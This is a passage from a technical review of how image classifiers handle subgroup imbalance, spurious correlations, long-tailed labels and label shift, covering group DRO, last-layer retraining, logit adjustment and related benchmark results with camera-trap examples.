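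$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the current loss on group g and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If day and night start with equal weights, the losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5, one update raises the weight of night to about 60%. It keeps rising until the network does at least as well at night as by day.

For convex losses, suitable fixed weights exist that could replace the algorithm, but finding them requires solving the worst-group problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Suppose that training could end at one of three models. The first has a loss of 0 by day and 1 at night, the second has the reverse, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But with a weight of w on day and 1 − w on night, one of the first two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or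 less, so no choice of w selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind.

They tested the methods on two image datasets. In Waterbirds, birds cut out of photographs are pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. The table gives accuracy in percent after the researchers tuned each method.

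| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Equal weight per group | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Most of the gain comes from weighting the groups equally, and group DRO adds three to six points. The two methods differed more on a third dataset, made up of sentence pairs. Equal weighting lowered worst-group accuracy there from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

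These results depend on strong regularisation. With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training image in every group, so even the worst group had a training loss near zero and group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The researchers then made the L2 penalty a thousand times stronger, so that the networks could no longer fit every image. Ordinary training now fitted the rare group poorly and scored 37.8% on it, while group DRO scored 86.7%. Importance weights also lose their effect in large networks because these networks can fit almost every training image.

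Even with regularisation, small groups had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss during training, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by validation. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

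### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on rare groups may have learned the features it needs but combined them badly. An image network turns a picture into a list of features, which its last layer combines into a score for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested these two parts on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. An ordinary network trained on this data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background improved from 38.4% to 94% on the same grey test. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background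 too much weight.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the network's feature layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Training that layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so it is quick and needs few images. The network should not have trained on these images before. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with held-out images than with reused training images, probably because a network's features fit its training images too well to show which features are reliable.

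The method can only use features that the network has learned. In another test, the researchers stacked two small pictures, with a handwritten digit on top as the shortcut and a car or truck below as the real subject. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not recover the subject well, but it could when the digit was wrong in just 1% of training images. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard a useful attribute before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers.

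Labelling every training image with its group is expensive, so later methods try to use group labels only on a small validation set. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the training images into two halves according to how clearly the network assigns them to the correct class. Images on which a shortcut misleads the network are more common in the less clear half, and a penalty during training discourages features that work in only one half. The method saves several versions of the network during training and retrains the last layer of each on group-balanced validation images. It chooses the best version after this retraining because a network with a poor last layer may have the best features. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best comparable method. The other methods' scores come from published papers with their own test procedures, which may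 explain part of the difference.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Most of these experiments use datasets with a strong spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets that together cover all four types of shift. Nine of the datasets contain images, including chest X-rays, and three contain text, but none comes from camera traps or street-level cameras. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random settings, selected the best and repeated it three times, training more than 10,000 models in total.

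To find out why some methods worked, they trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately, using either ordinary or balanced training for each. They balanced the data by group, or by class where the images had no group labels. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets assigned to each type.

| Main type of shift | Balancing the classifier (last layer) | Balancing the representation (features) |
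|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

These results fit the decomposition. Spurious correlations and class imbalance bias the middle factor and the class prior, and a new last layer can correct that by giving less influence to a shortcut or a common class. If night pictures are rare for every species, the problem lies in the features, which a new last layer cannot change. Balancing the features helped there, but only by about a point, and nothing helped with unseen attributes. However, the averages do not fully separate the four types of shift. Waterbirds, for example, has three of them, so some of the 8.1 points may come from correcting class imbalance.

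Methods that train the last layer separately also had the best overall scores. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets was 59.9% with ordinary training and 66.2% with deep feature reweighting. Nearly half of that gain comes from one dataset of chest X-rays, where the score rose from 41.7% to 75.8%, so the gain on a typical collection will probably be less than six points. Larger and more varied pre-training data, by contrast, raised worst-group accuracy consistently.

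A team also has to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules for making these choices without group labels, measuring each against the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average. The drop was only 1.8 points when they chose by accuracy on the worst class, and 2.7 points when they chose by class-averaged recall. The worst-class rule is easy to apply because it needs only species labels, but it can miss a weak group inside a strong class. In the earlier made-up counts, the fox is the worst class, so the rule would choose between models by their performance on foxes and overlook the deer at night.

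### What balancing can cost

Raising worst-group accuracy can increase false alarms. In the benchmark, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, and a classifier can raise its recall for a rare class by assigning that label more often. For example, a classifier that recognises 12 of 20 badgers and mislabels five other animals as badgers has a precision of 71%. A second classifier that assigns the badger label more often might recognise 18 but mislabel 40 other animals, which lowers precision to 31%. The second classifier suits a team that wants to miss no badgers and has people to check the results. For a map of where badgers live, the false alarms could be worse than the missed badgers.

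Another cost arises when a correlation is real and will continue. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common scheme that makes the label independent of the group in the weighted training set. Each example gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group, label})} = \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{label}\,|\,\text{group})}$$

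In one simulation, a group that makes up 20% of the population has a condition 13.5% of the time, while the rest have it 10% of the time. The overall rate is 10.7%, so cases in the smaller group get a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79. Over 3,000 simulated datasets, this weighting raised the share of cases missed in the smaller group by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed this harm.

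These were simulated tables of numbers, not images, but the same could happen with badgers that really are more common at night. Weighting the training images so that badgers are equally common by day and night would make the classifier miss more of them after dark. If the next site has no such pattern, the same weights remove a misleading clue. The choice of weights therefore depends on whether the team expects the correlation to last.

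### Evidence from field collections

The proportions of day and night images vary widely from camera to camera. In *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes*, Lanzini, Bruintjes and colleagues counted 2,342 daytime and 3,132 night images of deer in the full Caltech Camera Traps collection, with an uneven split at many locations. They do not report accuracy separately for day and night, so their paper does not show how much these differences affect a classifier's accuracy.

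Koh and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between world regions for a network trained to recognise land use in satellite images. Its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although the training set included both. A model used mainly in Africa would therefore be far less accurate than its average score suggests. But the test images also came from later years than the training images. When the researchers included images from the test period in training, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so much of the failure was due to change over time rather than the proportions of the regions.

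Group DRO did not help with these images, scoring 30.8% in the worst region, slightly below ordinary training. On the iWildCam camera-trap images, it lowered macro F1 at new cameras from 31.0% to 23.9%. The argument for worst-group training depends on deployment data being a mixture of the training groups. Images from a camera at a new location are not such a mixture, so improving performance on the worst of the 243 training cameras does not guarantee good performance on a new one.

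Volunteers' photographs have uneven proportions for another reason: people choose where to go and what to photograph. For *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) gathered 7.3 million plant photographs from the west coast of North America, uploaded to the nature app iNaturalist. About 90% come from land that people have heavily modified, which makes up 37% of the area, while about 2% come from wilderness, which makes up 48%.

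The researchers trained the same small network on different parts of the collection. A network trained on modified land was 11.3 points less accurate on wilderness photographs than on new photographs from modified land. It still did better on wilderness photographs than a network trained on wilderness, reaching 61.9% against 55.5%, averaged over types of land use. This was despite the researchers splitting the images one by one, which favored the wilderness network because pictures of the same plant could appear in both its training and test sets. The wilderness network had about a fiftieth as many training images, and quantity evidently mattered more than matching the habitat. The 11.3-point drop is therefore not a reason for a wilderness project to train only on wilderness photographs. The wilderness network did better only on the rarest species, scoring 18.1% against 10.8%.

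A change in proportions can also make the task easier. Every April, volunteers in the City Nature Challenge compete to record as many species as possible. A network trained on photographs from the rest of the year was 1.9 points more accurate on the Challenge photographs than on other photographs from the rest of the year.

The gap between groups of photographers was larger. A network trained on occasional users' photographs lost 23.1 points of accuracy on those from the most active users, while one trained on the active users' photographs gained 4.9 points on those from occasional users. Sierra and colleagues attribute this to active users taking better photographs, and suggest leaving out observations by people with fewer than 50 observations. The active users also supplied about three and a half times as many training images, which may explain part of the result. A vision transformer,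 a newer type of network, scored 79.0% on the occasional users' photographs, compared with 71.1% for a mid-sized standard network. Both lost about 23 points on the active users' photographs.

Sierra and colleagues also tested balancing by discarding images. They limited each species to 300 training photographs, which removed more than half the collection. Average recall rose only from 24.7% to 26.6% on rare species and fell from 70.9% to 55.0% on common ones.

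### Which images to collect next

A team can also label new images and choose which groups they come from, instead of reweighting or discarding the images it has. The obvious aim is equal numbers in every group, but that may be impossible if, for example, waterbirds rarely stand on land. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether full balance is the only good mixture. They modelled four groups, formed by two classes and one two-valued attribute. Each image had two sets of normally distributed features, one determined by the class and the other by the attribute. This model let them calculate the accuracy, averaged equally over the four groups, for any training mixture. A balanced training set gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the unbalanced mixtures they tested gave at least 91.8%.

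Some unbalanced mixtures do as well as balanced ones. Suppose that the training set has equal numbers of deer and foxes, and that 90% of the pictures of each species were taken at night. The time of day then carries no information about the species, so the ideal classifier ignores it, as it would with full balance. A real network would still need enough daytime pictures to learn how the animals look by day, but these may not need to make up half of the training set.

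Pan and colleagues also calculated the gradient of accuracy, which is the direction of change in the mixture that would raise accuracy fastest. It depends on how easily a classifier can recognise the class and the attribute from the features, and a team has to estimate this from trained models. Sometimes the gradient points away from full balance. In experiments on three image datasets and one text dataset, accuracy rose faster when the mixture followed the gradient than when it moved straight towards balance. However, they chose three starting mixtures for which their theory predicted a large difference, so the advantage would be smaller from a typical starting point.

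The same calculation can set the target for resampling. On one skewed version of Waterbirds, repeating images from small groups until all four groups were equal left worst-group accuracy at about 37%, the same as with no resampling. Repeating them only up to the proportions calculated from the gradient gave 54%. The calculation becomes harder as the number of attributes grows, and its main version maximises average accuracy over the groups, not accuracy on the worst one. It has not yet been shown to work on a collection with many species, times of day and seasons.

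## Long-tailed labels: most classes have few examples

A long tail harms a classifier in two ways. In the collection of 50,000 pictures that includes a dozen badgers, the network learns from the proportions to assign badgers a low probability, so it labels an ambiguous picture as a more common species. Arithmetic can correct this bias, but not the second problem, which is that a dozen pictures give the network very little information about what badgers look like.

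Class imbalance and a shortage of examples can occur separately. In a collection of five million pictures with 1,200 badgers, the network has plenty of badgers to learn from but predicts "badger" too rarely. Adding a constant to the badger score offsets this bias. In a collection with a dozen pictures of every species, no species has an advantage, but the network recognises all of them poorly. A constant can't fix this, because the network still lacks pictures of badgers from behind or in the rain, for example.

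### Rare classes suffer without any shift

*Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Ren, Yu et al., 2020) describes the long tail as a mismatch between training and test distributions. Classifiers do badly on rare classes even without that mismatch. Recall for a class does not depend on how common the class is in the test data, so a classifier that finds 9% of the bobcats in a balanced test set will also find about 9% of them at a site where bobcats look the same but are as rare as they were in training.

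Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, tested a case where the training and test sets both had long-tailed labels. They cropped objects out of LVIS, a collection of photographs with 1,203 object classes. The most common class had 50,550 training images and the rarest had one. After ordinary training, average recall was 45.5% for the 405 most common classes, 9.0% for the 461 in the middle and 0.3% for the 337 rarest.

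Their analysis of the first training steps explains how a network picks up the class frequencies. Suppose the network starts by giving each of K classes the same probability for every image. Each image of a class pushes that class's score up, and each image of another class pushes it down. If all images had the same features, the net push on class c, with $n_c$ of the N training images, would be proportional to

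$$K\,n_c - N$$

The number of classes times a class's image count, minus the total number of images, is positive only for classes with more than the average number of images. When this value is positive, training begins by raising the class's score for every picture, and when it is negative, by lowering it. With 10 species and 10,000 pictures, the value is +40,000 for deer with 5,000 pictures and −9,880 for badgers with 12, so training first lowers the badger score for every picture, even pictures of badgers.

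When a class has few examples, a network can fit its training images and still fail on new ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a network, with a correction for class frequency, on Places-LT, a collection of scene photographs with 5 to 4,980 training images per class. It recognised 84.2% of the training images from classes with more than 100 examples and 82.7% of those from classes with fewer than 20. On new images, it recognised 35.5% and 20.4%, respectively.

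### Correcting the learned prior

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derived their correction from Bayes' rule. For a given image, $P_{train}(y|x)$ is proportional to $P_{train}(y)\,P(x|y)$. If $P(x|y)$ is the same in deployment, we can divide out the old class prior and multiply by the new one:

$$P_{deploy}(y|x) \propto P_{train}(y|x)\,\frac{P_{deploy}(y)}{P_{train}(y)}$$

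A network's logit $z_y$ estimates the logarithm of $P_{train}(y|x)$, apart from a constant that is the same for every class. The corrected logit is therefore

$$z_y + \log P_{deploy}(y) - \log P_{train}(y)$$

If we treat all classes as equally common, the middle term is the same for every class, so we can drop it. This leaves $z_y - \log P_{train}(y)$, the usual form of logit adjustment.

Suppose that deer outnumber bobcats 9 to 1 in training, and that a certain blurred picture is four times as likely to come from a bobcat as from a deer. The probability that it shows a bobcat is

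$$\frac{0.1 \times 4}{0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.31 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.5 \times 4}{0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.80$$

with the training prior and with equal priors respectively. Before the correction, the bobcat logit is log(9/4), or about 0.8, below the deer logit. The correction raises it by log 9, about 2.2, relative to the deer logit and puts it 1.4 ahead.

With equal priors, the best prediction is the class under which the image is most likely. Menon and colleagues point out that always predicting this class also maximizes class-averaged recall, whatever the class frequencies are.

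A team can apply the correction to a finished network or build it into training. The second option is called balanced softmax. During training, the network's probability for class y is

$$q(y|x) = \frac{\pi_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training images. Training moves q towards the true $P_{train}(y|x)$, which is proportional to $\pi_y P(x|y)$. Since the formula already contains $\pi_y$, the factor $e^{z_y}$ only has to match $P(x|y)$. In deployment the team leaves out $\pi_y$ and chooses the class with the highest logit. Zhu and colleagues note that balanced softmax is algebraically identical to the training version of logit adjustment at its standard strength.

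Using both versions at once applies the correction twice. If a picture is twice as likely to come from a deer as from a bobcat, the probability of a bobcat under equal priors is 33%, and a network trained with balanced softmax should output about that. Adding another log 9 to the bobcat logit raises the probability to 82%.

Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, 5 to 1,280 training images per class, and a balanced test set. The table shows average recall in percent. The method in the last row, described below, trains the final layer separately.

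| Method | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 61.4 | 47.6 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
| Balanced softmax | 62.1 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Last layer retrained | 61.9 | 45.9 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Balanced softmax more than tripled recall on the rarest classes and lowered it by about four points on the common ones. The remaining 33-point gap between them probably comes mostly from the shortage of examples. The gap can be much smaller. On iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 species, balanced softmax raised recall to 69.6% on species with fewer than 20 images, about the same as the 69.3% on species with more than 100. Perhaps rare species there benefit from features that the network learned from their common relatives.

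A multiplier τ on the log prior sets the strength of the correction. A value of 1 is right if the network's probabilities are accurate, but they often aren't. On ImageNet-LT, the ordinary network gave rare classes 13% less probability on average than their share of the training images. On Places-LT, raising τ from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall on rare classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and reduced it on common ones from 35.5% to 31.2%. Average recall over all classes peaked at 30.7%, when τ was 1.3. On the four largest long-tailed datasets, tuning τ gained less than a point over the standard value. Zhu and colleagues seem to have chosen τ by its test results, so even that gain is somewhat overstated.

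### When the uncorrected answer is right

If each class is as common in deployment as in the training set and all errors are equally serious, the correction makes the classifier less accurate. Of 1,300 pictures like the blurred one, 400 show bobcats and 900 show deer. The correction labels them all "bobcat", which causes 900 errors instead of the 400 from labelling them all "deer".

Often some errors matter more than others. If missing a bobcat is c times as bad as missing a deer, a correction of log c minimises the total harm from errors. The answer for the blurred picture changes to "bobcat" once c exceeds 9/4. Adding the full log 9 treats a missed bobcat as nine times as bad as a missed deer, which few teams would choose deliberately. A team that considers it three times as bad should add log 3, about 1.1.

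*SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) measured how much long-tailed labels hurt performance on three medical collections. It kept the natural class frequencies in the test sets and reported both accuracy and class-averaged recall, shown here in percent. The middle column gives results for a loss function that gives rare classes more weight.

| Images and score | Ordinary loss | Class-balanced loss | Logit-adjusted loss |
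|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 41.0 | 30.9 | 22.2 |
| Chest X-rays, class-averaged recall | 13.6 | 17.3 | 24.6 |
| Skin lesions, accuracy | 75.3 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| Skin lesions, class-averaged recall | 58.1 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
| Blood cells, accuracy | 95.1 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Blood cells, class-averaged recall | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.8 |

On chest X-rays, logit adjustment nearly halved overall accuracy but raised class-averaged recall by 11 points. On blood cells, where the ordinary network already recognised almost everything, logit adjustment made little difference. The class prior has the most influence on images for which the network gives several classes similar scores.

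### Unreliable scores for rare classes

Adding a constant to each class's logit can correct a network's scores exactly only if they are wrong by the same amount on every picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, give an example with three pictures and a network trained on far more cats than leopards. The network gives "cat" a probability of 56% on a clear picture of a leopard, 70% on a distant, partly hidden leopard and 67% on a real cat. Correcting the distant leopard requires adding at least 0.85 to the leopard logit, but adding more than 0.71 makes the network label the real cat a leopard. No constant therefore gets all three pictures right.

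The Bayes derivation assumes that $P(x|y)$ is the same in training and deployment. This assumption can fail in practice even without dataset shift, because a dozen pictures are a poor sample of how a class can look. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) makes this objection to logit adjustment, noting that new images of rare classes remain widely scattered around the few the network has learned.

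Wang and colleagues learn the corrections from held-out labelled images. One version learns a constant for each class. Another also adjusts each class's score according to the classes competing with it on that image. The learned constants did better than the log prior on most of nine benchmarks, because they can capture biases unrelated to class frequency. The per-image adjustment helped considerably in some text tasks and in diagnosing rare diseases, but it added little on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist.

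### Weighting and resampling by class

The oldest way to help rare classes is to weight each training image by one over the frequency of its class. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argued that this goes too far, because each new picture of a class adds less information than the one before. They replace the number of images n with an effective number,

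$$E_n = 1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

where β is between 0 and 1, and weight the class by $1/E_n$. With β at 0.999, 10 badger pictures have an effective number of 9.96 and 10,000 deer pictures have one of about 1,000. A badger picture then gets 100 times the weight of a deer picture, where plain inverse frequency would give it 1,000 times the weight.

Chen and Su's results for this loss are mixed. On skin lesions, it lowered accuracy by 16 points and also lowered class-averaged recall. One possible reason is the fading of weights that Byrd and Lipton observed. Menon and colleagues argue that logit adjustment avoids this by demanding a larger margin for rare classes. For a bobcat picture whose logit is m ahead of deer, the two losses are

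$$9\log(1+e^{-m}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log(1+9e^{-m})$$

with inverse-frequency weighting (relative to deer) on the left and logit adjustment on the right. When m is large, both are close to $9e^{-m}$, so the adjustment should eventually fade as well. They differ most on pictures that the network gets badly wrong. There the weighted loss pulls nine times as hard as it does for a deer picture, while the pull of the adjusted loss never exceeds that of an ordinary one. A single mislabelled or unrecognisable bobcat can therefore do less damage under logit adjustment.

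Resampling changes how often the network sees each class. Undersampling discards pictures of common species, which lowers accuracy on those species. Oversampling repeats pictures of rare species, so the network may see the same dozen badger pictures thousands of times and memorise them. It also sees fewer different pictures of common species, such as deer, in the same number of training steps.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares balanced sampling, logit adjustment and the two combined on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, with 5 to 500 training images per class. All three versions also used the paper's own method of varying image backgrounds. Balanced sampling reached 64.3% accuracy on common classes and 18.2% on rare ones, and logit adjustment reached 62.4% and 26.1%. Combining them raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it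 to 48.7% on common ones, and overall accuracy was lower than with either method alone. This is another case of double correction, since balanced sampling already removes the class frequencies that logit adjustment subtracts.

### Training the last layer separately

Decoupled training first learns features from all the images in their natural proportions, then fits a new last layer on class-balanced samples. The features are learned from the full variety of deer pictures, and only the last layer is trained on heavily repeated badger pictures. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) credit Kang and colleagues with showing in 2020 that features learned from the natural proportions can support good recognition of rare classes. Kirichenko and colleagues later found the same for spurious correlations.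 In the ImageNet-LT comparison, retraining the last layer raised recall on rare classes from 8.8% to 27.0% and lowered it on common classes by four points, much as logit adjustment did.

Terven and colleagues tested whether retraining the last layer improves a network already trained with balanced softmax. They froze the network's features and retrained that layer on batches with equal numbers from each class. Accuracy on rare classes rose by a further 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT, 6.9 on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT. However, they kept balanced softmax during retraining. By the derivation above, combining its log prior with balanced batches biases the classifier towards rare classes. That may explain part of the gain, and also why overall accuracy fell on ImageNet-LT.

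A simpler method rescales the last layer without retraining it. Each class has its own weights in that layer, and the method shrinks the weights of common classes, which are often larger. Menon and colleagues found this pattern when they trained using gradient descent with momentum, but when they used Adam, another popular training algorithm, the weights of common classes were no larger than those of rare classes, or were even smaller. Rescaling therefore doesn't help some networks, although it did about as well as logit adjustment in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used momentum.

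### Common and rare species in iWildCam

The iWildCam images in WILDS have long-tailed labels and also a change of camera location. The ten most common of their 182 labels, including "empty", account for about 69% of the images. Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized image network, and tested it on new days at cameras seen in training and on new cameras.

| Training method and score | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
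|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, accuracy | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Equal weight per label, accuracy | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| Equal weight per label, macro F1 | 42.2 | 26.2 |

Even at familiar cameras, macro F1 was 29 points lower than accuracy, because macro F1 weights every species equally and the network did badly on many of the rare ones. At new cameras, accuracy fell by 4.1 points, or about a twentieth, and macro F1 fell by 16 points, or about a third. A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the network worked nearly as well at the new cameras.

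The size of these drops depends on which cameras are in the test set. On a validation set from 32 other new cameras, accuracy was lower (62.7%) but macro F1 was higher (37.4%). Koh and colleagues explain that the proportion of empty images varies between the sets, and that some rare species appear in one set but not another. Label shift also affects macro F1, so not all of the fall in macro F1 reflects poorer recognition.

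Giving every label equal total weight made all four scores worse. A plausible reason is that a rare species may appear in only a few bursts from one or two cameras. Heavy weights then make the network more likely to memorise those bursts, including their backgrounds, which don't help it identify the species at another camera.

### Fine-tuning foundation models

Pre-training on a very large collection can partly make up for the shortage of examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* introduces LIFT, which leaves CLIP's own parameters fixed and trains a small add-on with the logit-adjusted loss. Changing all of CLIP's parameters reduced accuracy on rare classes.

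*CUE* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares LIFT with LiVT, a network of similar size trained without a foundation model. On ImageNet-LT, LiVT scored 73.6% on common classes and 41.0% on rare ones, a gap of 33 points. LIFT scored 80.2% and 71.5%, a gap of 9. These classes are everyday objects, though, and the web images used to train CLIP, the foundation model behind LIFT, probably included many pictures of even those that were rare in the fine-tuning data.

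The benefit is smaller for identifying species. According to Chen and Su, LIFT improved overall accuracy by 26% on ImageNet-LT and 25% on Places-LT over the best of four methods without a foundation model, but by only 4% on iNaturalist 2018. On iNaturalist, LIFT was 6.3 points better than LiVT on rare species but 6.5 points worse on common ones, so its accuracy was higher on rare species than on common ones.

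Chen and Su then fine-tuned CLIP on their medical images with the logit-adjusted loss. Its class-averaged recall was higher than that of a small network trained from scratch on skin lesions (72.4% versus 65.9%) and blood cells (98.2% versus 95.8%), but lower on chest X-rays (20.8% versus 24.6%). The two networks have different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, but CLIP's pre-training on web photographs evidently helped little with X-rays. Using features from CLIP's second-to-last layer raised recall on the rarest X-ray classes from 11.3% to 14.2% but lowered it on classes of medium frequency, and class-averaged recall fell slightly.

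Fine-tuning can also make a foundation model lose knowledge it already has. Zhang and colleagues found that after fine-tuning with LIFT, CLIP misclassified many pictures of rare classes that it had classified correctly zero-shot, usually as a related class. They attribute this to training labels that treat all incorrect classes as equally wrong. In a collection with many wolves and few jackals, each wolf picture trains the model to give "jackal" a lower score, although the two animals share most of their features.

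The CUE method adds a second training signal that treats similar classes as partly correct. It uses CLIP to find the five most similar classes for each picture and a language model to list related classes for each label. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy on rare classes rose from 74.3% with LIFT to 82.0% with CUE. With only CLIP's classes, accuracy was 81.6%, and replacing them with random classes reduced it to 75.0%, so the similarity of the classes matters. The gains on rare classes were much smaller on the other datasets, at 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.6 on iNaturalist.

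### Adding images of rare classes

New pictures of badgers would address the shortage directly, but Koh and colleagues call it incredibly challenging to collect enough examples of rare species, because species are so unevenly distributed across the globe. Other projects or the web may be the only source of more pictures.

Added pictures also change the training prior. If the team with a dozen badgers among 50,000 pictures adds 500 badger pictures from elsewhere, badgers become about 42 times as frequent in the training set, and the badger logit will tend to rise by log 42, about 3.7. If badgers are still as rare at the team's cameras and the team wants to minimise total errors, it should subtract 3.7 from the badger logit, or the classifier will raise too many false alarms. The new pictures can also introduce a spurious correlation. If they are all daytime close-ups by photographers, the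 network may learn to recognise that style of photograph and still miss a badger on a night-time trail.

Creating synthetic examples avoids the need to search for real ones. Terven and colleagues describe an early method, SMOTE, which creates new examples of a rare class by blending existing ones. If the existing examples are twelve daytime photos of badgers, the blends can't show what a badger looks like at night. A later method, LEAP, works on a network's features and transfers variation from common classes to rare ones. This would mean assuming that badgers vary with pose and light in the same way as deer.

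Lanzini and colleagues rendered pictures of a rare species with a graphics engine, then altered them to resemble real camera-trap photographs. The altered pictures led to considerably fewer classification errors on that species than the unaltered renderings did. Such pictures have the usual problem of appearance shift, since a network can learn details of the rendering that no real animal has.

Synthetic examples can also make recognition worse. Terven and colleagues created artificial features near the boundary between a class and its strongest competitor, hoping to define the boundaries of rare classes more precisely. Even after they fixed a scaling error that had made the training signal from these examples about 30 times too strong, accuracy on the rare classes of CIFAR-100-LT was about four points lower than with retraining the last layer alone. The strongest competitor of a rare class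 is usually a common class, so the artificial examples lay close to common classes and pulled the boundary in the wrong direction. Terven and colleagues recommend comparing any more complicated method with retraining the last layer alone before crediting it with a gain on rare classes.

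## Label shift: class frequencies that change from place to place

Two places can both have long-tailed labels and still differ in which classes are common. Suppose that deer, foxes and badgers make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the pictures in one valley, and 5%, 15% and 80% in the next. Neither valley has a longer tail, because the frequencies are identical when sorted from most to least common. But the frequency of each animal's label differs between the valleys, which is label shift, so a classifier trained in the first valley will tend to favour deer in the second, where most pictures show badgers.

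Class frequencies in farm records also vary from place to place. In *DirPA*, Reuss, Gikalo and Körner (2026) studied how well classifiers recognise crops from satellite data in several European countries. Grassland is the most common class in both their German data (42%) and their Austrian data (51%). Among the remaining fields, maize is the most common in Lower Saxony (22%), while forest and vineyards are the most common in Austria (13% each).

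A simple measure of label shift is the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between the two shares of every class:

$$d = \sum_y |P_{train}(y) - P_{deploy}(y)|$$

It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 2 if the two places have no class in common. For the two valleys it is 0.75 + 0 + 0.75, or 1.5.

### Correcting the predictions

As in the derivation of logit adjustment, the unchanged $P(x|y)$ lets us correct the probability of each class by multiplying it by $r_y$, the ratio of the new class prior to the old one. The corrected probabilities must add up to 1, so we then rescale them:

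$$P_{deploy}(y|x) = \frac{r_y\,P_{train}(y|x)}{\sum_k r_k\,P_{train}(k|x)}$$

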